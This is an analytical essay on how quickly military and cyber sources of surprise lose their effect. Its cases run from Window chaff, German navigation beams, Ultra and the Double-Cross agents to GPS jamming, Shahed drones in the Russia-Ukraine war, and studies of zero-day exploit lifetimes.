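The 791 bombers that attacked Hamburg on 24 July 1943 used Window, and 12 of them (1.5%) failed to return. The loss rate in the previous six heavy raids on the city had been 6.1%. A staff report at the time claimed that Window had saved 78 aircraft that night, but the saving calculated from the report's own percentages is about 36.

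The loss rate rose to 2.2%, 3.5% and 4.0% in the next three major raids on Hamburg, the last on 2 August. By the second raid, German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber. They broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and the pilots searched for targets by eye. German learning explains only part of the rise in losses. Repeated raids on one city usually brought heavier losses even when the bombers did not use Window, and the last force flew through violent thunderstorms.

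*Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of a Canadian official history, quotes a German radar operator whose crew tried the new method over Berlin in August. The crew disliked flying among so many other aircraft, but they saw about 20 bombers in a short time against the light of the fires. On 31 August, Britain lost 7.6% of the 622 bombers it sent to Berlin.

Berlin was a long flight, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Hamburg's. Over all 33 major raids on Germany from late July to mid-November, Webster and Frankland put losses at 4.1%, compared with 4.7% in the spring campaign against the Ruhr. The share of bombers damaged fell more, from 11.5% to 6.6%, partly because Window still confused the radar that aimed the guns. Window therefore kept some value after the Germans had adjusted to it. By early 1944 many German fighters carried a new radar that the standard strips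 did not affect. Britain could jam it only after capturing one in July 1944, when a German crew landed in Suffolk by mistake.

### The navigation beams

In 1940 German bombers found British targets at night by flying along a radio beam until they reached a second beam that crossed it. The British could pick up the same signals, so the Germans gave them information each time they switched the beams on.

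NSA's *Beams from Germany* describes how R. V. Jones, a young physicist who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Staff, uncovered the first system, Knickebein. His evidence was an intercepted message of 5 June, reports on crashed bombers and some salvaged documents. When he briefed the cabinet on 21 June, one sceptic asked why the Germans needed a beam, since British pilots managed without one. A British study the next year found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had hit their target had come within five miles of it. On the afternoon of the briefing, a meeting of officers leaned towards cancelling the search flights until Jones threatened to tell Churchill, and the next flight found both beams.

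Britain was jamming Knickebein by September, when the heavy night raids on London began. The Germans relied increasingly on a more precise system, X-Gerät, which a specialist unit used to mark targets with incendiaries. The British built jammers for it but set them to the wrong tone, so the jamming failed to protect Coventry on 14 November. Corrected jammers were working by early 1941, about five months after the system's first use over Britain. The British had a counter to a third system, Y-Gerät, almost as soon as the Germans began using it regularly. They used an idle BBC television transmitter to send the system's own signals back, at low power at first so that the Germans would suspect their own equipment.

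The Germans were mostly using up a stock of earlier work, though from Berlin this may have looked like an inventive series of surprises. They had developed X-Gerät before the war and were well advanced with Y-Gerät by the summer of 1940. Both systems, like Knickebein, relied on radio beams, so once Britain had people listening for beams, each new one was easier to find and jam.

### Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. Acting on a decoded message left no physical evidence, but an unexplained loss could make the enemy suspicious, so the British supplied explanations. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the crews would see it. Few people knew about Ultra, and commanders were not supposed to act on it without a plausible cover.

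Too many successes could reveal that the British were reading Enigma messages. After sinking the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, the British used decrypts to hunt the supply ships that served German warships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty planned to spare two of them to make the losses look less suspicious, but British warships ran into both by chance. A German inquiry still concluded that the cipher was safe. Investigators could blame spies, direction-finding or radar, and German experts thought nobody could break Enigma fast enough for the results to matter.

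German caution did damage Ultra once. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats received an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Britain could not read their messages for about ten months. The German navy had wanted better security in general and had not discovered the break, but this routine precaution hurt the Allies more than years of using Ultra carefully had.

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. In 1974 Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, claimed that Churchill had known Coventry was the target and let the Germans bomb it to protect the secret. Most historians reject this claim. Decrypts had warned of a large raid, but analysts expected it on London or the south. Churchill turned back to London on the evening of the raid, apparently to be there for the attack. British listeners found German navigation beams crossing over the Midlands that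 afternoon, and the air force sent up more than 100 fighters, but they achieved very little.

In April 1943, American codebreakers learned Admiral Yamamoto's travel plans, which forced a real choice between using the information and protecting its source. Fighters flew more than 400 miles to shoot him down, which was hard to pass off as luck. Further patrols in the area made the interception look more routine, and Japan did not abandon the code.

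### The Double-Cross agents

The British security service, MI5, controlled practically every German agent in Britain. A committee chaired by John Masterman, an Oxford historian, decided what these agents could report. For years they sent mostly true information that was harmless or arrived too late to be useful.

Britain's most valuable double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. He invented 27 sub-agents, so that when he made a mistake he could blame one of them and dismiss him. One supposedly lived near Liverpool, where he would have seen the ships gathering for the invasion of North Africa in 1942. To explain why he had not reported them, MI5 told the Germans that he had fallen ill and died, and they sent money for his widow.

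In 1944 the British used this trust in Operation Fortitude, which was meant to convince Germany that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Garbo tried to warn his German controllers of the Normandy landings a few hours before they began. The operator in Madrid was not listening, so the warning arrived too late, and Garbo complained bitterly. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion. The German high command soon halted armoured units heading for Normandy, although historians disagree about how much his message influenced this decision.

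According to Whaley, Fortitude held 19 German divisions near Calais until 66 days after the landings. Some had little transport and could not have moved quickly anyway. But the Germans clearly kept expecting a second landing for weeks, and in July they told Garbo he had won the Iron Cross. Garbo told them the Allies had cancelled the Calais attack because Normandy had gone so well. MI5 then used its agents to mislead the Germans about where their flying bombs were landing.

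Axelrod thought a double agent would probably be useless after one major lie. Garbo remained credible after his because it was a prediction, which can fail for innocent reasons, and because his German controllers' careers depended on him. In 1941 another agent, code-named Snow, returned from Lisbon and said he had told the Germans that he was under British control. MI5 stopped using him, but the Germans kept trusting other agents from the same period, including Tate, who was still in radio contact with them in May 1945.

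### Time, place and false alarms

Whaley thought that keeping a new weapon's existence secret depended on tight security and that deception could do little to help, but that deception was the main cause of surprise about place, time and strength. This distinction roughly matches the division between expendable sources of surprise, such as secret weapons, and renewable ones, such as the choice of place and time.

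The Germans repeatedly fell for imaginary invasions, a trick they had used themselves. After giving up on invading Britain in 1940, they kept pretending that they would. Whaley estimates that Britain wasted 38 division-years as a result, the equivalent of keeping 38 divisions in the wrong place for a year. The British then threatened to invade France, Norway and the Balkans in turn. Whaley estimates that the Germans wasted about 74 division-years, a tenth of their army's total from 1943 on.

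That total is too high. It includes about 30 division-years for a series of British feints against France in 1943. Later historians mostly consider the feints a failure, because the Germans moved divisions out of the west while they were under way. Still, less than a year later, Operation Fortitude convinced the Germans that a largely imaginary invasion army was in south-east England. Many German officers already thought Calais was the obvious place to land, so Fortitude only had to reinforce that belief.

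Bomber losses rose when decoy air raids were repeated in September 1943. On 22 September, 29 aircraft imitated a major raid on Oldenburg while more than 700 attacked Hanover, 80 miles away. Under 4% of the bombers were lost. The next night's decoy was only 25 miles from the real target, and losses were 5.1%. Four nights later the distance was 30 miles and losses were 5.6%. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* attributes the higher losses to the shorter distances, which let fighters reach the real target within minutes. This is a better explanation than the possibility that the Germans were learning to ignore decoys.

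On 29 September the British used no decoy, but the Germans were still fooled. A controller guessed that the target was Bremen and sent his fighters there. The guns at Bremen opened fire, probably at those fighters, and the fighters' flares looked like British target markers. The controller announced that bombs were falling. The real attack was on Bochum, 120 miles away, and the British lost only 2.6% of the attacking force. Jones concluded from this episode that a controller who had guessed wrong would tend to read new reports as confirming his guess.

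Unlike most deceptions, false alarms can become more effective with repetition. Before three German warships escaped through the English Channel in February 1942, the Germans increased their jamming of British coastal radar a little each day. Operators grew used to the interference, and many blamed it on the weather. Egypt's yearly exercises had a similar effect on Israel in 1973.

Even a trick that the enemy sees through can be useful. Before the battle of El Alamein in October 1942, the British set up dummy guns and let the Germans work out that they were fakes. The British then replaced the dummies with real guns at night.

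Commanders can also reuse an old deception after a long gap. In 1917 the British general Edmund Allenby had an officer "lose" a haversack full of false plans near Gaza. Reuss (1993), in *Surprise and Deception in the Early War Years, 1940-1942*, notes that Archibald Wavell, who learned the trick from Allenby, used it at least twice in exercises between the wars and won easily. Commanders copied it several times in the Second World War. But the British army never made such methods part of its doctrine, and Reuss thinks the knowledge survived mainly in Wavell. An army can keep inventing deceptions only while it has people who know how.

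### Does deception wear out?

Whaley's book has a section on "the permanency of stratagem" ("stratagem" is his word for strategic deception). He treats deception as a game of incomplete information and asks whether better communications could end it. Followers of Clausewitz had argued that the telegraph would carry warnings faster than armies could march. In 1966 Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that a surprise air attack could not decide a war, but in 1967 Israel largely decided a war with one.

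Whaley supposes that the sceptics are right about attackers who rely on secrecy alone. Attackers who also deceive can use the faster channels to spread false information. This answers the argument about technology well, but it doesn't address repetition. A victim might learn to distrust one kind of evidence even if deception in general never became obsolete.

Suspicion did grow in some cases. From March 1942 German counter-intelligence in the Netherlands forced captured radio operators to keep in touch with the Special Operations Executive, the British organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe. London overlooked missing security checks and dropped more than 50 agents into German hands. Some staff in London had doubts, but the deception collapsed only after two prisoners escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland. By April 1944 the Germans had given up and sent London a mocking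 farewell. The deception had worked for well over a year before evidence from outside the German-controlled channel ended it.

Suspicion without such evidence is much less useful. In January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying parts of the plan for an attack in the west. Allied officers wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers. They were genuine, but Germany then adopted a different plan, so trusting them became a mistake as well.

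A defender who knows that the enemy lies still doesn't know which reports are false. Suppose an attacker can land equally well at either of two beaches, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender believes every sign of an attack, the attacker can plant false signs at the beach he won't use, and if the defender always does the opposite of what the signs suggest, the attacker can plant them where he will land. A defender who chooses by tossing a coin is right half the time, however often the attacker has tried the trick before. With five equally good beaches, a random guess is right one time in five. The defender can do better only with a source that the attacker can't manipulate, or with enough mobile reserves to wait until the landing site is known.

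The British learned from Ultra which of their agents' stories the Germans believed, so they could drop a story that was failing and build on one that worked. Whaley thought the deception plan needed the tightest security, since a victim who obtained it could work out the truth.

### How vigilance fades

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the British air force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour.

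Armies can rotate tired operators, but over the years they also lose people who remember the last surprise. If a fifth of an intelligence staff leaves each year, only about 11% of those who lived through a surprise will still be there ten years later. Their successors can read the official inquiry, but they will mostly have experienced alarms that no attack followed. An attacker who can wait may therefore regain some of the advantage that an earlier surprise used up.

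The table gives rough replacement times, taken from the cases above where possible.

| Source of surprise | Type | What use destroys | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Expendable | Its secrecy at once, and much of its effect on fighters within weeks | About a year, until Britain could jam the new German radar |
| Navigation beams | Expendable | Each system's secrecy, because the enemy can hear it | Years to develop, or weeks if another is ready |
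| Broken cipher | Expendable, but cover stories can preserve it | Nothing directly, though each unexplained loss adds risk | About ten months for the U-boat cipher |
| Double agent | Expendable, but a good excuse can preserve it | Some trust with each major lie | About two years to build up an agent like Garbo |
| False alarms and decoys | Renewable | Little, and false alarms may gain from repetition | Hours to weeks |
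| Choice of time and place | Renewable | Only the option used on that occasion | Days to months, depending on how fast forces can move |
| An enemy's mistaken belief | Renewable while the belief lasts | The belief, if events disprove it | Unpredictable, since the deceiver must find or create another |
| People who can invent deceptions | Renewable | Nothing | Years to train, and peacetime neglect can lose them |

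## How fast new weapons lose effect in the Russia–Ukraine war

Historians used records of bomber losses to work out, years after the raids, how quickly Window lost its effect. In Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, the air force announces within hours of each attack how many drones it has stopped, and soldiers have logged whether individual shells hit or missed. Few earlier wars have left such detailed figures on how quickly new weapons lose their effect, although both sides in Ukraine have reasons to slant theirs.

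### Two accounts of the Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a committee of Congress that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the figure was 6%. Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute in Washington, gave no data. In a footnote, he credited Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

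The other account comes from confidential Ukrainian military assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. In them, the hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. According to The New York Times, the researchers gathered data on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian guns fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. They counted only observed hits. According to the assessments, the final rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and many landed unobserved.

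The two accounts give roughly the same final accuracy but different rates of decline. If accuracy fell by a steady proportion, it halved every 12 days on Patt's figures, whereas a fall from, say, 50% to 10% over five months means it halved about every nine weeks.

Both accounts could be right if Russian jammers reached the three fronts at different times. Suppose accuracy on each front drops from 60% to 6% within six weeks of the jammers' arrival, and they arrive in February, April and June. With equal numbers of shells on each front, the combined rate falls to 42%, then 24%, then 6%. Soldiers on any one front would see accuracy collapse within weeks, while the combined rate would decline over half a year. *Electronic warfare. The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (Carmona, 2023) summarises a report in The Economist that dated the shell's failure to a single month, March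 2023, which fits the faster account. Ukraine already had some Excalibur shells in 2022, so the six weeks probably run from the start of effective jamming, not from the shell's first use in the war. Hit rates for each front would show whether this explanation is right, but the assessments remain secret.

At 70% accuracy, a crew needs between one and two Excalibur shells for each hit, and at 6% it needs about 17. Each shell costs around $100,000 and takes extra time to program. Ukrainian gunners had largely abandoned Excalibur before the United States stopped sending it in late 2023.

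### How jamming defeats satellite guidance

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites about 20,200 km up, and those signals are extremely faint when they arrive. The Zhitel, a Russian jammer, can transmit at 10 kilowatts. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* roughly calculates that even at the Zhitel's full range of 30 km, its jamming is at least 71 decibels stronger than the satellite signal. Every ten decibels is a factor of ten, so the jamming is more than ten million times as powerful.

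Encryption lets a military receiver reject false signals, but it can't help if noise drowns out the real one. An enemy may also be able to record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it slightly altered, which could make the weapon miscalculate its position.

A better defence against jamming is an antenna that blocks signals from the jammer's direction. An antenna can in principle block one fewer direction than it has elements, so a four-element antenna can block three jammers. The defender then adds jammers, so the attacker adds elements. Russia's Kometa antennas, which it fits to drones and glide bombs, have gone from 4 elements to 8, 12 and 16.

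Most guided weapons also carry an inertial system, which tracks their movements without an outside signal but becomes less accurate over time. A bomb fitted with a JDAM, an American guidance kit for ordinary bombs, lands within about 5 m of its target with GPS and within about 30 m without it. A bomb that misses by 30 m may still damage a large depot, but it probably won't damage a gun.

A powerful jammer reveals its position to enemy artillery and can disrupt its own side's radios and satellite navigation, which RUSI thinks has happened to the Russians regularly.

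### Glide bombs, rockets and radios

Ukraine received a version of the JDAM guided bomb that can glide up to 80 km. Its first use, in February 2023, surprised the Russians, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by between 20 m and more than a kilometre. The Americans delivered an improved version in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. Even so, it was above 60% for much of the year, according to Ukrainian assessments. Anyone who had measured only in the first few weeks would have mistaken a temporary setback for a permanent loss of effectiveness.

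The guided rockets that Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launchers are harder to judge, because the assessments did not measure them. One senior Ukrainian officer told the Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year. But according to the same report, Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, though jamming could push them 15 m or more off target. Ukrainian crews sometimes destroyed the jammers with drones before firing. In January 2024, Ukraine's command also asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which do not depend on a satellite signal.

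The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, did much better, with nearly 90% hitting their targets. According to the assessments, it succeeded because its small size makes it hard for Russia to detect and intercept. That would protect it from missiles but does not explain its resistance to jamming. A ground-launched version did badly, partly because of jamming. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of troops in such a war that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". If he is right, some weapons count as failures because nobody tried them again, even though a small repair could have made them work.

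Patt also said that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks. He gave no data for either claim. The first is plausible, since a radio has to transmit and the enemy can study its signals. The second can't be true in general, given the GBU-39. Patt's most useful comparison is between drone units with their own programmers, which achieved about 50% "efficiency", and units that waited for a company to change the software, which struggled to reach 20%. Better units may be more likely to have programmers, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

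### The Shahed and its successors

Russia began importing the Shahed-136, a slow, propeller-driven Iranian attack drone, in 2022 and soon built its own version. The drone stopped surprising Ukrainians long ago, but Russia has kept it useful by modifying it and launching it in far greater numbers. Launches rose from about 400 a month before the summer of 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

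Ukraine's first cheap defences against Russian drones were jamming and machine guns mounted on trucks. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports that jamming was diverting almost half of the drones around the end of 2024. Russia fitted antennas that resisted jamming and added large numbers of decoys. By autumn 2025, the drones were getting through more often. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* put the hit rate at 15–20%, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, put it at almost 19% in some months.

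Ukraine's next counter was the interceptor drone, which a pilot steers into the Shahed using a thermal camera. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, while Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine tested interceptors in combat in 2025 and that their sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026. In March, an average of 8% of Russian drones reached their targets. By May, Ukraine was stopping around 95%.

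These percentages depend on whether decoys are counted. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. If the 8% refers to all launches and only strike drones count as hits, about 13% of strike drones got through. But Frontliner gives a decoy share of 35–40% for large attacks in 2026, close to December's 40%, so a change in the share of decoys cannot explain the improvement.

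Russia then switched to jet engines. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 and 600 km/h, up from about 185 for the older model, and can outrun most interceptors. An air-defence executive quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* said gun crews used to have about a minute to spot and engage a drone and now had six seconds. The increase to 600 km/h alone would cut a minute to about 19 seconds, so either the six-second figure is exaggerated or crews lose a fixed amount of time before they can fire.

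A Ukrainian expert warned about the jet-powered drones in CEPA's April article, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief said on 4 June that Russia planned to make them half of its strike drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. One engineer told The Kyiv Independent that his team already had prototypes fast enough to catch the jets, because Russia had introduced the jets slowly. Ukraine had therefore understood the problem early but had too few of the new interceptors. By late August it had tested four types (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*), and the defence minister was talking of scaling up production to thousands.

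Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. The figures since August come from Ukrainian officials. Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) gives the figures for September and December. For October, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives an interception rate of 66%, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports 2,688 jet drones shot down. Together, these imply about 4,070 launches. The late November counts are in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

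| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2,800 | About 60% | About 1,120 |
| September | 2,730 | About 55% | About 1,230 |
| October | About 4,070 | 66% | About 1,380 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 in a week | 77% | 255 in a week |
| Early December | – | 80% | – |

The late November figures work out at about 4,800 launches and 1,090 jets getting past the defences over 30 days. Each jet drone's chance of getting through had therefore halved since September, from 45% to 23%, but the number getting through had fallen by only about a tenth because Russia was launching so many more. For comparison, some 375 of the 7,500 drones launched in May got past a 95% defence. Russia had made its drones more dangerous for at least half a year, although Ukraine was adapting to them quite quickly. (A drone that Ukraine fails to stop does not always hit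 anything, so these counts overstate the damage.)

Ukraine has recovered much of its interception rate, but interceptions are not yet as cheap as they were. According to *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026), the jet-powered drones are dangerous mainly because they get past the cheap layer of the defence, which keeps the rest affordable. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that F-16 fighters were making 40% of the kills and that missiles for them were in short supply.

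The share of drones stopped on a single day can be very misleading. On 30 September Ukraine reported stopping a record 84% of jet-powered Shahed drones in a 12-hour raid, two days after President Volodymyr Zelensky put the average at 57%. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* called it a "significant tactical breakthrough", but Ukraine took another two months to approach that rate over a full week.

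### The Iskander missile

The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile that Ukraine can stop only with its best systems, mainly the American Patriot. In autumn 2025, reports spread that Russia had changed the software to make the missile manoeuvre more sharply in its final dive. RUSI's *Iskander* examined a record of Russian strikes to check whether the interception rate had fallen.

Ukraine shot down 20 of 128 Iskanders and similar North Korean missiles (about 16%) from the start of 2025 up to the summer, then 67 of 179 (37%) from June to September. In the first 24 days of October it shot down 14 of 78 Iskanders (18%), which mostly returned the rate to its earlier level. Ukraine made 52 of the 67 summer interceptions in just six engagements, and it stopped none of the missiles in 36 of the 50 summer attacks. Many of those missiles were probably aimed at places that no Patriot battery covered.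 RUSI still finds a downward trend in the interception rate since about 2024 when it counts only places known to have a Patriot launcher.

RUSI considers two changes to the missile plausible, a steeper path and better decoys. A steeper path would bring the missile down faster and give it more force for turning, since that force rises with the square of speed. Better decoys would fit the reports of new software more closely. There is no firm evidence for either change.

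A year later, the interception rate was much lower. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* reports 26 interceptions out of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November 2026. But Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, while Russia was launching about 120 missiles. Without reserves, Ukraine could have stopped only one missile in ten even if every interceptor hit. The shortage of interceptors is enough to explain the 8%, so the figure is very weak evidence of whether Russia's changes to the missile still work.

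### Drones that jamming cannot stop

In 2024 Russia started using small attack drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Early versions had about 10 km of fibre, and later ones 20 km or more. The drones helped Russia cut Ukrainian supply roads in its Kursk region that winter, and in 2025 Ukraine fielded large numbers of its own.

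Both armies now understand exactly how fibre-optic drones work. They have hung nets over many kilometres of supply road and given soldiers shotguns, but no counter is as cheap and wide-reaching as a jammer was against radio-controlled drones. The fibre does limit the drones, because its reel takes up weight that could go to explosives and the line can snag or break.

Other drones use software to fly the last part of the attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows its image even if jamming cuts the link. Ukrainian developers have claimed that this raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures come partly from people with products to sell, and the gain should shrink when the camera loses sight of the target. Still, a defender who has spent heavily on jammers needs a different kind of defence against both types of drone.

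### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's most famous surprise of the war depended on secrecy much more than any of these weapons did. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, used 117 small drones to attack four bomber bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. It had hidden the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Near the bases the roofs opened by remote control, and pilots steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. A lorry meant for a fifth base caught fire.

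Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days to prepare. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft hit and $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, and satellite photographs roughly supported the lower figure. Even ten was a serious loss, since Russia no longer builds most of the types involved.

Within hours of the attack, Russian police were searching lorries. Russia moved bombers to more distant bases, sped up the building of aircraft shelters and cut off mobile internet more often in regions it thought were at risk. The SBU could hardly have driven a second convoy up to the same bases that summer. But Russia had still lost the destroyed aircraft, so part of the gain did not depend on the trick working again.

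Spiderweb did not end Russia's bombing. In October 2026 Ukraine shot down 14 Kh-101 cruise missiles, which Russian bombers launch. A method that takes 18 months to prepare would be far too slow to produce repeated surprises against an enemy that starts searching vehicles the same day. It could still surprise a different country, as when Israel's smuggled drones hit Iran's air defences only 12 days after Spiderweb. Israel had clearly been preparing for much longer than that, but news of Spiderweb did not warn Iran in time.

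### Secrecy, cheap changes and the quality of the figures

The Ukrainian evidence fits the view that a new weapon loses its secrecy within hours or weeks of first use, but may stay effective for years if its owner can alter it cheaply. The Shahed is in its fifth year of use, and the JDAM regained its effectiveness after an upgrade, while Excalibur got no effective upgrade in time. Patt's comparison of drone units also supports this view.

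But who controls the design may matter as much as the kind of weapon. Russia builds its own drones and launches many of them straight from the factory. Ukraine had to report Excalibur's failures to Washington and wait, and a senior Ukrainian official told the Post that nobody answered. Ukraine might have kept the shell useful for longer if the manufacturer's engineers had worked beside its gunners. American officials denied that bureaucracy had slowed them and said that some fixes had taken only hours or days, but gave no examples.

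Almost all the numbers come from people with an interest in them. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the munitions assessments wanted attention for their requests, so they had reason to stress failures. Air-defence commands reporting their own results have reason to stress successes. The figures for Russia's losses and hit rates are mostly Ukrainian estimates.

Dramatic declines also attract more attention than weapons that keep working. Many discussions of modern war cite Excalibur's 6%, which comes from a footnoted statement, while the GBU-39's 90% is far less well known. An average of the best-known cases would therefore make decay look faster than it is.

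A weapon can also seem to lose effect because its targets have changed. HIMARS first struck large ammunition depots and command posts within easy reach. By the second year, according to the officer who called it ineffective, crews were increasingly firing at less important targets. The results would have become less impressive even if every rocket had hit its target.

The Shahed series avoids some of these problems because it covers thousands of launches a month over several years and the reported rates fall as well as rise. Since autumn 2025 the advantage has changed sides roughly every four to six months. Russia had it until about February 2026, Ukraine from March to June, and Russia again from July. At that pace, Russia can keep the advantage only if its next version arrives before Ukraine has built enough fast interceptors. By early December Ukraine was already stopping four out of five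 jet-powered Shaheds.

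## How long zero-day exploits last

Victims of a software attack often have nothing physical to examine, unlike soldiers in Ukraine, who can take apart a crashed drone. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or cause an effect. It can work for months before defenders discover it. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

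Estimates of how long zero-day exploits last range from days to a decade, partly because researchers have measured three different things: how long an exploit stays secret while nobody uses it, how long attackers can use it before anyone notices, and how long it keeps working after the software's maker releases a fix.

### Secret and unused

The best evidence on unused exploits comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND Corporation study based on records of 207 exploits. One private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for a state's arsenal.

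On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and the day an outsider made it public. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average is partly a projection, because more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the records ended. Ablon and Bogart estimate that the average plausibly lies between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

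The collision rate is the share of a stock of zero-days that others independently find and disclose in a given period. It was about 5.7% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years studied.

The collision rate and the average lifetime are somewhat inconsistent. At a steady loss of 5.7% a year, the average exploit would last about 17 years, but an average of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13% a year. Some of the gap is probably because 5.7% is the median of yearly rates that varied a lot, and because the lifetime estimate uses only 127 of the exploits. Someone holding 20 exploits would have 15 left after five years at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher rate. At either rate, an unused exploit has a persistence of roughly 0.9 a year in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, which is high enough to make waiting attractive.

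The holder can't tell which exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between kinds of flaw, between operating systems, or between programs with public and secret source code, though their sample may have been too small to show one.

People who trade in exploits report much shorter lives. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days to both attackers and defenders. He said they last about one year on average, with a range from one month to three years. If he is right, a stock of 20 exploits would almost certainly be gone within five years.

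Brown may well be right about exploits for sale, and RAND about those that a skilled team finds and keeps to itself. In the RAND data, exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, close to Brown's figure. More people have handled a traded exploit, and one research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its work to several buyers. Exodus also announced in 2016 that it would disclose flaws from its subscription service after 90 days, which would shorten the lives that Brown saw.

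Other researchers have found higher rates of rediscovery. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined 2,649 flaws in four widely used products and found that more than one party had discovered 268 of them, or 10.1%. The share was 21.9% for Android, 17.1% for the Firefox browser, 6.2% for the Chrome browser and 2.4% for OpenSSL, a library of encryption code. They put the overall rate at 10–15%, compared with earlier estimates of 1–6%.

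Herr and colleagues studied popular products that large numbers of people search for flaws, often for a reward and with similar tools. BUSBY was looking for flaws it could keep, and experts searching by hand often find different flaws from those that automatic testing finds. A database of reported flaws also leaves out the unreported ones, which last longest. Herr's higher rate is therefore probably a better guide to flaws that many people are hunting for, and RAND's rate is probably better for flaws that a specialist has chosen to hoard.

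Neither study could count flaws that two parties had each found and kept secret, so rival states' arsenals may overlap more than either rate suggests. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or that flaws are so hard to find that few searchers succeed. If they are plentiful, fixing one does little to disarm an attacker, who can find another.

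### In use but undetected

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, and the attacks had lasted 312 days on average. Axelrod and Iliev use this figure as a benchmark for stealth. If the risk of discovery is constant, an exploit that lasts 312 days on average has about a 30% chance of surviving a year of use, compared with roughly 90% for one kept unused for a year.

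Stuxnet lasted longer than average. It used four zero-days and stayed hidden for 17 months by damaging Iran's centrifuges gradually and erasing itself afterwards. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that this delayed Iran's programme by about six months. They also infer that relying on four zero-days gave its makers a reason to use it soon. If Stuxnet needed all four, and each had a 90% chance of lasting another year, the weapon had a 66% chance of lasting that long.

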